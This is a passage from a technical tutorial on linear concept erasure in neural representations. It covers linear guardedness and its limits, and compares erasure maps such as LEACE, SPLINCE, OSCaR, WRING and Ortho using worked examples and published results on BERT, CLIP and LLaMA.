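Suppose that the heights in group B have variance 4 instead of 1. The group means are unchanged, so Σ_XZ and V are the same as before, and the remainder still linearly guards the group. But a classifier that accepts everyone whose height is above 1 accepts 16% of group A and 31% of group B. If the threshold is −1 instead, it accepts 84% of A and 69% of B, so the advantage switches to group A.

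*LEACE* uses the term "statistical parity" for equal average scores across groups. Kleindessner and colleagues define demographic parity in terms of decisions, so the classifier must accept the same share of each group. Guardedness guarantees equal average scores but not equal acceptance rates.

The threshold at 1 can also be used to guess the group. Assigning every point above it to B and the rest to A is right 57% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error rate is not a convex loss. In a more extreme case, 90% of group A's scores are −1 and 10% are 9, while all of group B's scores are 0. Both means are 0, so the best linear predictor under a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, is a constant. Yet a threshold at −0.5 identifies the group correctly 95% of the time.

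This gap between loss and accuracy matters for fairness, because a classifier's decisions are what affect people. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, therefore consider a second definition based on accuracy, under which no linear classifier may beat guessing by more than ε. For two groups of equal size, they prove that this does limit differences in decisions. The idea is to use the decision itself as a guess about the group. If a classifier accepts a share a of one group and b of the other, the guess is right with probability ½ + |a − b|/2. Since this can't exceed ½ + ε, the acceptance rates differ by at most 2ε. (They state the bound as 4ε because they add the gap in rejections to the gap in acceptances.)

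For the heights with variances 1 and 4, the best threshold is 1.36, which identifies the group 58% of the time. So ε is about 0.08, and no threshold can make the acceptance rates differ by more than about 16 percentage points. This bound holds however unevenly the two groups are spread over the task's classes. But a projection can't always make ε small. In their results on Tukey medians, Haghighatkhah and colleagues give datasets that no single projection protects well.

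A stronger condition, quadratic guardedness, also requires the groups to have equal covariances, which would rule out the example with variances 1 and 4. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) studies this condition and reports that enforcing it naively, with a different map for each class, can add class information to the data.

### New data and smaller groups

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute Σ_XZ. He and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. After erasure, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as it must, but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the network.

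Guarding an attribute in a whole dataset also does not guard it within each class of the task. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B are surgeons, and in both groups a linear score is on average 1 point higher for surgeons than for non-surgeons. The average score is then m_A + 0.8 in group A and m_B + 0.4 in group B, where m_A and m_B are the averages among non-surgeons. Guardedness makes the two group averages equal, so m_A must be 0.4 lower than m_B. Members of A therefore score 0.4 points lower on average than members of B, both among surgeons and among non-surgeons. Anyone who knows a person's occupation can use the score to make a better guess about their group.

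He and colleagues prove this in general for two-valued tasks and attributes. If the two are associated, a representation can't guard the attribute both overall and within each task class unless it loses all linear information about the task. They measured the leak on chest X-rays, again with collapsed lungs as the task and chest tubes as the attribute. In one test they fitted the erasure on the same data they then examined, so the overall guarantee held exactly. A logistic probe that was also given the diagnosis still detected tubes with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic classes. These signals are weak, but erasing the differences within each class instead lowered the AUROCs to 0.502 and 0.483. The overall guarantee then no longer held.

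Even a representation that is completely independent of the attribute can still reveal it when combined with the task label. In an example from the same paper, the task label and the attribute are independent coin flips, and the representation is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The representation alone carries no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the attribute exactly.

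### What a later classifier can give away

People who train an occupation classifier on representations with gender removed would like its predictions to be free of gender too. Ravfogel and colleagues study whether they are for log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities with the logistic function or, for several classes, the softmax. They measure how much a log-linear model can learn about the attribute by how far its cross-entropy can fall below that of the best constant predictor. A representation is log-linearly guarded, up to ε, if this difference is less than ε. A difference of exactly zero is equivalent to linear guardedness.

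In ordinary information theory, processing data can't create new information about anything. This rule doesn't hold when we can only use linear models to extract the information, because processing can turn information that a linear model can't use into information that it can.

If the representation is guarded up to ε against thresholds on a linear score, the predictions of a later two-class linear classifier reveal less than ε about the protected attribute. Someone who sees only "yes" or "no" can guess the same group every time, or guess one group for "yes" and the other for "no". The second rule is itself a threshold on a linear score, so they could do at least as well by thresholding the representation directly.

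The theorem assumes that the guarantee covers thresholds. For the proof, Ravfogel and colleagues replace ordinary log-linear models with versions that output a probability of either δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of a threshold the input falls. The heights with variances 1 and 4 guard the group against ordinary logistic models but not against the two-valued ones, so the theorem doesn't apply to this example, and the decision to accept or reject does reveal something about the group.

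When a linear classifier has more than two classes, its predictions can reveal the group even if the representation linearly guards it. Suppose group A consists of equal clusters around (1,1) and (−1,−1), and group B of equal clusters around (−1,1) and (1,−1). Both groups have mean zero, so the representation linearly guards the group. A four-class classifier with weight vectors (1,1), (−1,1), (−1,−1) and (1,−1) picks the class with the highest score, which is the one whose weight vector lies in the same quadrant as the point. Two of the quadrants belong to A and two to B, so the predicted class reveals the group.

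The boundary between any two of these classes is a straight line, and the four scores carry no linear information about the group. Picking the highest score is the nonlinear step. Earlier work on INLP overlooked this when it argued that a linear layer after the erasure, such as a language model's output layer, could not recover the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the example to any data that hyperplanes divide into regions where all points have the same attribute value, a condition that real representations may not meet. For such data, some multiclass model has predictions that reveal almost the full one bit of information about a two-valued attribute.

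They also tested how much gender information leaks in practice, using BERT representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios. They compressed these to 256 dimensions and removed gender with R-LACE. Linear probes then did at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. Next, they trained classifiers to distinguish between two occupations, for 15 pairs such as physician and nurse. The predictions revealed much less about gender than the original representations did. Two-class classifiers trained to expose gender revealed somewhat more, because R-LACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new biographies.

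Classifiers with more classes revealed far more about gender when trained to expose it. Ravfogel and colleagues tried between 2 and 64 classes and trained each classifier together with a second model that inferred gender from the predicted class. With 4 to 8 classes, the second model recovered gender perfectly. Training selected whatever classes best revealed gender, so they had nothing to do with occupations. The two models together form a small neural network with one hidden unit per class, so a very small nonlinear network can still read gender from the remainder.

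The experiment does not measure how much an ordinary classifier for all 28 occupations would reveal about gender, and the theorem for two classes sets no limit on it. Measuring this requires comparing the classifier's predictions for men and women.

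## What else is lost with the concept part, and do other maps lose less?

Deleting the concept part removes everything that lies along the same directions, whether or not it relates to the attribute. In the running example, the horizontal coordinate also varies within each group, and the orthogonal projection sets it to zero for every point. Other maps are equally good at preventing linear classifiers from detecting the group, but they replace the coordinate with something other than zero.

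### Filling in the deleted part

To guard the attribute, a map has to send the whole concept subspace V to zero. Suppose a projection P has V as its kernel. Since Px∥ = 0, the result Px depends only on the remainder x⊥. Applying P to the difference Px⊥ − x⊥ gives zero, so this difference lies in V. Every such projection therefore has the form

Px = x⊥ + Kx⊥,

where K is a linear map that turns the remainder into a vector in V. In other words, P deletes the concept part and fills the gap with something computed from the remainder.

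The orthogonal projection is the case K = 0. In the example, the remainder is the height x₂, so each of these projections sends (x₁, x₂) to (ax₂, x₂) for some number a that we can choose. The point (2,1) becomes (a,1).

### LEACE: the smallest average change

The method that gave *LEACE* its name chooses the K that changes the representations least on average. Assume that the data have mean zero. The change to a point is x − Px = x∥ − Kx⊥, so the average squared change is

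E‖x∥ − Kx⊥‖².

LEACE replaces the concept part with its best linear prediction from the remainder. The change to the representation is then the prediction error, which least-squares regression minimises.

In the example, the regression slope is the covariance of the two coordinates divided by the variance of the height, or 0.5/1 = 0.5. LEACE therefore sends (2,1) to (0.5,1). At height 1, the average horizontal coordinate is 1.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, and LEACE moves every member of both groups to the midpoint, 0.5.

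The average squared change is 1.75, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection. LEACE can achieve a smaller change, even though x⊥ is the point of V⊥ nearest to x, because guardedness doesn't require the new points to lie in V⊥, and (0.5,1) doesn't. The advantage holds only on average, since the orthogonal projection leaves (0,1) where it is, while LEACE moves it by half a unit.

The usual formula for LEACE looks different but describes the same map:

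r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

Here W is the whitening matrix (Σ_XX^½)⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the representations and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse when one exists). Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. Whitening makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. Perpendicular parts are then uncorrelated, so neither helps to predict the other, and orthogonal deletion is the best choice. Multiplying by W⁺ returns the result to the original coordinates. In the example, Σ_XX has rows (2,0.5) and (0.5,1), and the map has rows (0,0.5) and (0,1).

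Regression gives the best linear prediction of each coordinate and of every weighted sum of coordinates. The same map therefore minimises the average change in every norm that comes from an inner product, including Euclidean distance. If the concept part and the remainder are uncorrelated, the best prediction is zero, and LEACE is the orthogonal projection.

### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

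A small average change can still damage the few directions that a task depends on. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore use the task labels Y as well. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the map with the smallest average change that satisfies two conditions:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The first condition guards the attribute. The second leaves the covariance between representation and task label exactly as it was.

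Suppose that in the example the covariance with the task label points along (1,1). SPLINCE must then send (1,0) to zero and (1,1) to itself, and in two dimensions these conditions determine the map. Since (0,1) is the difference between these two vectors, it goes to (1,1), and so does (2,1).

The table compares the three maps. The third column gives the share of the task covariance, measured by squared length, that each map preserves. The last column gives the score from the classifier x₁ + 2x₂ with its weights frozen. The original point scores 4.

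| Map | (2,1) becomes | Average squared change | Task covariance kept | Frozen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | (0,1) | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.5,1) | 1.75 | 62.5% | 2.5 |
| SPLINCE | (1,1) | 2 | 100% | 3 |

The general formula is P = W⁺T(UᵀT)⁻¹UᵀW, again for data with mean zero. The columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the space perpendicular to WΣ_XZ. The columns of T are an orthonormal basis of the space spanned by WΣ_XY and all directions perpendicular to both WΣ_XZ and WΣ_XY. Replacing T with U gives LEACE.

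SPLINCE has a solution only if the two covariances have no direction in common. If the task covariance in the example pointed along (1,0), no map could both remove that direction and keep it. Even when the directions are only close, SPLINCE can change representations a lot. With a task covariance along (10,1), it would send (2,1) to (10,1), and the average squared change would be 92. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort representations because it prioritizes preserving the task covariance over keeping the change small.

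### Frozen and refitted classifiers

All three maps lose the same information, although their frozen scores of 2, 2.5 and 3 suggest that SPLINCE loses the least. Each map's result is a fixed vector multiplied by the height, so anyone who knows the map can recover only the height from the result.

Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same kernel, models trained after either deletion make identical predictions for every input, under two conditions. The model must depend on the representation only through a weighted sum of its coordinates, as in linear or logistic regression, and the training loss must have a unique minimum and include no penalty on the weights. The proof uses an invertible linear map F that turns the results of the first projection into those of the second. Weights θ for the first set of representations and F⁻ᵀθ for the second give the same scores,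 so the lowest achievable loss is the same for both. Because the minimum is unique, F⁻ᵀ must map the first model's fitted weights to the second's, so their predictions match.

For example, suppose a classifier scores each point at twice its height. The shortest weight vectors that give these scores are (0,2) after the orthogonal projection, (0.8,1.6) after LEACE and (1,1) after SPLINCE, with squared lengths of 4, 3.2 and 2. Many classifiers are trained with a penalty on squared length (regularisation), which the theorem excludes. The penalty for the same scores is half as large after SPLINCE as after the orthogonal projection, so training shrinks the scores less.

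A projection's kernel determines what a linear model can still learn. What the projection puts in place of the removed component matters only if the classifier is frozen or regularised.

### Results on Bias in Bios and in language models

Holstege and colleagues tested the regularised case on versions of Bias in Bios where the task was to tell professors from everyone else. They varied how strongly gender correlated with being a professor. At the strongest setting, 90% of the men in the training data were professors and 90% of the women were not, while the test data had no such correlation. They fine-tuned BERT on 75,000 biographies, applied each projection to its last layer, and refitted a regularised logistic regression. The comparison methods were LEACE and SAL, and with two genders SAL is the plain orthogonal projection.

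As the correlation grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than both, overall and on the combination of gender and occupation with the lowest accuracy. When the penalty was very weak, the differences disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

At the strongest setting, LEACE kept 7% of the task covariance by squared length and SAL kept 0.1%. The gender direction and the professor direction must therefore have been within about two degrees of each other. To restore the full covariance, SPLINCE has to stretch what is left roughly thirtyfold. This probably explains its advantage, because after so much stretching a classifier needs only small weights, and the penalty on weights hardly affects it.

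They also ran the methods on all 28 occupations, where gender and occupation are less closely linked. The gaps between men's and women's true-positive rates are in percentage points.

| Map | Accuracy, frozen | Gap, frozen | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| SAL (orthogonal) | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
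| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

With a frozen classifier, the orthogonal projection lowers accuracy by three points, while the oblique ones lower it by almost nothing. Refitting the classifier removes this difference, even though these classifiers were regularised. No map narrows the gender gap by more than about two points, so the choice of map has little effect on fairness on this dataset.

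Language models are a harder case because refitting their last layer usually takes too much computation. Holstege and colleagues gave Meta's open-weight Llama models short prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They wanted to erase the stereotype information and protect the factual information. Before erasure, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 in Llama 2 7B. All three maps reduced this factor to between 0.79 and 0.85.

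The factor for the factual score was 15.7 before the intervention. It fell to 5.9 with SAL and 12.1 with LEACE, but rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE. Applying SPLINCE to the last nine layers instead of only the last one raised it to 78. A map can evidently keep a covariance and still change the model's behaviour. A developer who wants the model to rely on facts may welcome the increase, but a researcher studying how the original model behaves would be measuring an effect that the map created.

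This exaggeration is visible in an experiment on photographs. Holstege and colleagues took 10,000 small greyscale portraits in which smiling and wearing glasses were strongly correlated, and used SPLINCE to erase information about smiling while preserving information about glasses. The method tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without.

### Rotating instead of deleting

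SPLINCE protects one task, but people use word vectors and other general-purpose representations for many tasks, some of which need the attribute. In *OSCaR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, which should infer from "A matriarch sold a watch" that a woman sold a watch. A model built on GloVe vectors gave this inference a probability of 97%, which fell to 16% after projection removed gender from the vectors.

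Dev and colleagues wanted to break the link between gender and occupation without removing gender itself. Their method takes one direction for each concept and changes only the plane they span, leaving the other d − 2 dimensions as they are. It keeps the first direction fixed and rotates the second until the two are at right angles. Vectors in between rotate proportionately. If the directions start 60 degrees apart, the second rotates by 30 degrees, and a vector halfway between them rotates by 15.

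The OSCaR paper tested its method on about 1.9 million sentence pairs in which neither sentence implies or rules out the other, such as a doctor buying a bagel and a woman buying a bagel. It added two sets of about 47,000 pairs each in which gender determines the relation, as when "lady" implies "woman" or rules out "man". The paper reports that OSCaR reduced stereotyped inferences about as well as projection did and kept more of the valid ones.

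OSCaR's rotation is one-to-one, so it deletes no information, and anyone who knows the two directions can undo it. *VERB* (2021), which presents a tool for visualising such methods, notes that OSCaR makes the two concepts orthogonal as wholes but can leave associations between individual words. OSCaR is therefore useful for weakening a particular stereotype, but it can't guarantee that a classifier will be unable to predict gender.

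### Side effects in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP turn images and texts into vectors in the same space, and users search or classify images by the cosine similarity between their vectors and those of texts. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* measures how deleting one attribute in this space affects the others. It uses CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors for FairFace, a set of portraits labelled by gender, race and age. The paper deletes ten INLP directions for one attribute at a time, then trains linear probes for all three.

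| Ten directions deleted for | Gender probe | Race probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| Age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Deleting ten age directions hid gender more thoroughly than deleting ten gender directions did. Most of this damage was unnecessary, because after only five age deletions the age probe already scored just 30.0%, while the gender probe still scored 94.0%. The next five deletions removed almost no more information about age but nearly all the information about gender. A large part of the problem is therefore that INLP deletes too many directions.

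The same paper proposes adding a neutral component back after the deletion. A random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) predicts the attribute for each example, and the method averages the representations whose predictions are least certain. It then projects this average onto the deleted subspace and adds the result to every remainder. In the running example, each point (0, x₂) would become (c, x₂), with the same c for every point. Adding a constant can't reveal the attribute, and a refitted classifier with a constant term would adjust that term to offset it. But cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, so the constant can matter in CLIP.

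Adding the neutral component seems to matter only a little. When three models assigned photographs to 52 occupations without further training, adding it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 51.4%, from 51.0% to 51.3% and from 53.7% to 54.3%, with standard deviations of around half a point. The differences between groups in how often the models predicted each occupation stayed about the same.

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, argue that projection can strengthen biases that nobody was checking. They define the bias of a text query v between two groups as the difference between its cosine similarities to the two group directions. Deleting the concept part shortens v. For any concept at right angles to the deleted subspace, the bias is therefore multiplied by

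‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖,

which is greater than 1 unless v had no concept part. If the concept part accounts for 20% of the squared length, biases on all perpendicular concepts grow by 12%. For concepts that are not perpendicular, a second term can add to the increase or reverse it.

When someone ranks images for a single query, the factor multiplies every similarity equally and leaves the order unchanged. Any change in the order comes from deleting the concept part, which gives everything else relatively more weight. The factor matters when a classifier compares one image with several texts, because each text has its own factor.

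Their alternative, WRING, rotates the concept part instead of deleting it:

v′ = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w.

Here w is a unit vector in the concept subspace that is equally similar to every group direction. Suppose three perpendicular axes stand for "indoors", "outdoors" and "labrador", and the query is (4,3,5). Its similarity to "labrador" is 0.71. Deleting the background leaves (0,0,5), which raises that similarity to 1. WRING gives (3.54,3.54,5), which is equally similar to both backgrounds and keeps the similarity to "labrador" at 0.71. The method needs a separate direction for each group. The running example has only a single horizontal axis, and no nonzero vector on it is equally similar to (1,0) and (−1,0).

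Gerych and colleagues compared projection with WRING on FairFace, CelebA and a set of dog pictures, using three versions of CLIP. They searched for words such as "attractive" or "ambitious" and measured skew, which is how far each group's share of the top results departed from its share of the whole dataset. In each test they removed one attribute from the query and measured how much the skew on another attribute changed. Both methods usually reduced the skew on the targeted attribute by similar amounts. Projection changed the skew on the other attribute more than WRING did in 51 of the 54 comparisons they tabulate.

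The size of the effect varied greatly. On CelebA, removing race from queries about behaviour in one version of CLIP changed the gender skew by 20.5 hundredths with projection and 0.5 with WRING. In the corresponding test on FairFace, the changes were 2.5 and 0.1. CelebA has no race labels, so Gerych and colleagues had CLIP guess them, and the largest numbers are therefore the least certain. Their measure also counts a fall in skew the same as a rise, so the results show that projection has less predictable side effects, but not that these are usually harmful.

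WRING's advantage over projection was smaller for hair colour classification on CelebA after gender was removed. Accuracy for the worst-served gender rose from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and to 80.6% with WRING. For the worst-served groups by age, skin tone and nose shape, the two methods' accuracies were within 0.7 points of each other, and both were slightly below the unmodified model's.

### Holding the other concept scores fixed

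If we know which other concepts matter, we can protect them explicitly. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, explain image classifiers by erasing sets of concepts and checking whether the prediction changes. They represent each concept by a vector c_j from CLIP's text encoder and take the dot product c_j·z as its score in an image's representation z. Their erasure rule, Ortho, finds the nearest vector r that has a score of zero for each erased concept and its old score for every other concept on the list:

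r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t).

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC, and t is the list of desired scores. The formula comes from using Lagrange multipliers to minimise ‖r − z‖² subject to Cᵀr = t. If the concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the formula reduces to the plain orthogonal projection.

When the vectors for the erased concept and the concept to preserve are not perpendicular, erasure can raise a classifier's score even though the erased concept had been contributing positively. In the running example, the erased concept has the vector (1,0). If the concept to preserve has the vector (1,1), the point (2,1) has scores of 2 and 3. The new point must score 0 and 3, so it is (0,3). The frozen classifier x₁ + 2x₂ gives the new point a score of 6, up from 4 for the original.

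Ortho also fails to guard the group in this example. It sends every point to (0, x₁ + x₂), so the group means become (0,1) and (0,−1), and a probe can identify the group 72% of the time if the groups are normally distributed. LEACE and SPLINCE keep the kernel of the orthogonal projection and change its range, while Ortho keeps the range, which is at right angles to the erased concept, and changes the kernel. Holding a correlated concept's score fixed preserves any information the score contains about the erased concept.

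The rule also becomes unstable when concepts are nearly parallel. For two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9, erasing one while holding the other fixed moves the representation 2.3 times as far as plain deletion. Canizales and colleagues pruned pairs with a similarity above 0.9 from their vocabularies, which had 150 to 300 concepts.

One test of erasure in CLIP's space used separately trained detectors for two concepts, "wings" and "horns". Erasing "wings" barely changed the score for "horns", from 0.51 to 0.52. Erasing "horns" lowered its own score only from 0.51 to 0.32 and also lowered the score for "wings" from 0.10 to 0.06. A detector trained on images can therefore still partly detect a concept whose text vector has a score of zero.

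In practice, Ortho's main advantage over LEACE was speed. The search for explanations tries many combinations of concepts, and LEACE has to recompute its map for each one. With LEACE, the search found no minimal sets of concepts sufficient for a prediction within the limits on depth and time. No erasure method was consistently best at covering many images with a few explanations.

### When plain orthogonal projection is the better choice

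For someone who will train a new, lightly regularised classifier, the oblique maps offer no benefit, and the orthogonal projection is simpler because it requires only the differences between group means. LEACE also needs the full covariance matrix, which for BERT's 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries. These can be estimated from unlabelled data, but the estimates must be accurate and match the population on which the map will be used. If the relation between the concept part and the remainder changes, LEACE replaces the concept part with a wrong prediction. SPLINCE also needs task labels, and Ortho needs a list of everything worth protecting.

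When the goal is to explain a frozen classifier, the orthogonal projection has a clear meaning because it lowers the score by exactly the concept part's contribution, which is 2 of the 4 points in the example. LEACE lowers the score by only 1.5 because it keeps the half point that height alone would predict. The drop under orthogonal projection therefore measures everything that reaches the score through the concept directions, including the part that the remainder could have predicted, which LEACE's drop leaves out.

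## What does deleting the concept part reveal about a classifier?

To find out how much a classifier relies on an attribute, one can freeze its weights, give it the remainder x⊥ instead of the full representation x, and see how the output changes. For a linear classifier, the change equals the concept part's contribution, w·x∥, which is 2 of the 4 points in the running example.

### Interactions and unfamiliar inputs

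With a nonlinear classifier, the change in score also includes interactions between the two parts. Suppose the classifier in the example is f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂. Deleting the concept part lowers the score of (2,1) from 6 to 2. The concept part alone accounts for 2 of the 4 points lost, and the other 2 come from the product, which depends on both parts. The deletion test assigns the whole interaction to the protected attribute.

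The remainder may also be unlike anything in the training data. If the group means were (5,0) and (−5,0), hardly any training point would have a horizontal coordinate near 0. Training would then barely constrain a flexible classifier's output for (0,1), so a large change in output might have nothing to do with the group.

The position of the origin matters for the same reason. If every point in the example were 10 units further right, deletion would still set the horizontal coordinate to 0, far outside the data. The linear score of the shifted point (12,1) would fall from 14 to 2, a drop of 12, of which 10 would come only from the choice of origin. Subtracting the mean before deletion avoids this.

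### The average effect of removal

The change in score varies between inputs. Deletion lowers the score of (2,1) by 2 points but raises that of (−1,1) by 1 point, from 1 to 2. On average, it lowers scores in group A by 1 point and raises those in group B by 1 point, so the average change over everyone is zero. Ignoring sign, the average change is 1.17 points if the groups are normally distributed.

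An early definition of an average effect comes from Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*. They adapted the average treatment effect, which in a medical trial is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated patients. In their version, the treatment is the removal of a concept from the representation. The effect is

Σ_c |E[p_c(x)] − E[p_c(x′)]|,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and x′ is the representation without the concept. It ranges from 0 to 2. In this definition, opposite changes can cancel, as they do in the running example. In their experiments, Feder and colleagues instead took the absolute differences for each text first and then averaged them, which prevents this.

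They removed the concept by retraining BERT rather than by projection. The retraining made the concept hard to predict while keeping a chosen related concept predictable, and they then trained a new classifier on the result. For gender and race, they could check the estimates against a known answer. Their sentences, each expressing one of five moods, came from templates, so they could swap the names and pronouns and measure how much the original classifier's predictions changed. They also tried INLP, a projection method.

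| Attribute and training data | Swapping names in the text | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, uncorrelated with mood | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strongly correlated | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, uncorrelated with mood | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, strongly correlated | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

INLP gave an effect of race 42 times as large as the swap did. Swapping a concept and removing it are different changes, so even a perfect removal would not necessarily reproduce the first column, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP also removed related concepts that it was not set up to preserve.

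### Random directions and restored labels

Almost any damage to a representation makes a network perform worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds two controls to the deletion test. The first deletes the same number of random directions. If this hurts performance as much, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the property. The second appends the correct labels of the deleted property to the representation and retrains the output layer. If the missing property caused the damage, performance should recover.

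"Amnesic Probing" used INLP to delete linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) removed 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9%. Restoring the part-of-speech labels after this deletion raised accuracy to 97.3%. Deleting 264 random directions instead lowered it only to 89.7%. When BERT could not see the word, accuracy started at 57.0% and fell to 33.3% after the part-of-speech deletion, but only to 54.6% after random directions were deleted.

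The results for phrase boundaries show why probing alone can't establish whether a model uses a property. A probe could tell with 83% accuracy whether a word ended a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information did not lower the model's word-prediction accuracy at all. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion lowered word-prediction accuracy.

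For syntactic dependencies, which describe each word's grammatical relation to another, INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but the random control also fell to 12.3%, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%. With so little of the representation left, we can learn almost nothing about dependencies from these results.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three properties, using methods that delete far fewer directions. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each deletion, with accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy before deletion was 94.1%.

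| Deleted property | INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, deleting random directions lowered accuracy more than deleting the chosen ones for two of the three properties. With Mean Projection and LEACE, deleting 12 to 45 random directions had almost no effect, while deleting the property clearly lowered accuracy. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to nearly 97% after either method. The results therefore still support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP, 7 with Mean Projection and 4 with LEACE, which fills in some of what it deletes.

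Both controls have weaknesses. A concept direction may contain much more of the variance than a random direction, which in 768 dimensions contains 1/768 on average. A larger effect than the random control shows that the deleted directions matter more than typical ones, but possibly for reasons other than the concept. Restoring the labels also gives BERT information it may not have had before. Elazar and colleagues found that adding the labels without deleting anything raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means reaching roughly 97% or 98% rather than the original 94%.

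Comparing against one random direction isn't enough either. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that results for random directions varied so much that a single draw could, by chance, make a relevant feature look irrelevant. Adding a random direction, rather than deleting one, can also change results. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), pushing a language model's representations along a single random direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths.

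### Part of speech at every layer

If erasing a property at an early layer has only a small effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property, because later layers might recompute it from the surrounding words. In one experiment, *LEACE* erased part of speech from a single layer of BERT at a time and let the later layers run as usual. The erasure had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although probes predicted part of speech best at earlier layers.

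The paper's second experiment, called concept scrubbing, erases the property at every layer. Erasing it at one layer changes the input to the next, so the procedure works through the layers in order, fitting LEACE to each one only after erasing the property from those before it. The experiment used seven language models from Meta's LLaMA family and the research group EleutherAI's Pythia family, with about 4 million tokens each for fitting and testing. The control erased a random subspace of the same size, redrawn for each batch of text to average out the variation between draws. The table gives the prediction loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

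| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random subspaces | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The models depend on directions that carry part of speech. *LEACE* interprets the larger losses under SAL, the plain orthogonal deletion, as a sign that SAL damages other useful features. It warns that using SAL alone would have overestimated the effect.

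The last row suggests that even the LEACE figures are too high. It gives the loss of a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies. All seven models did worse than this predictor after SAL, and three did worse after LEACE. Lost information can't explain that, because the predictor uses no information about the context. At least part of the increase must come from frozen layers responding badly to unfamiliar inputs.

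### Gender in occupation classifiers

*LEACE* also erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios. With the occupation classifier frozen, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. More than half of the typical gap in this classifier therefore depended on the gender directions. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. The refitted classifier evidently relied on other features that produce different results for men and women, so its gap is weak evidence of what the original classifier used.

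The result for the frozen classifier does not hold for every network. In Holstege and colleagues' comparison, LEACE narrowed a frozen classifier's gap by only about two percentage points.

In both experiments, deletion barely changed accuracy. Amin, Nemeth and Jesser (2025), in *Bounded Degradation in Latent Representation Under Bias Subspace Removal*, explain this pattern with a theorem that bounds how far deletion can shift a classifier's scores. The shift stays bounded unless the classifier's weights align strongly with the deleted direction. For a linear classifier, a bound of this kind follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

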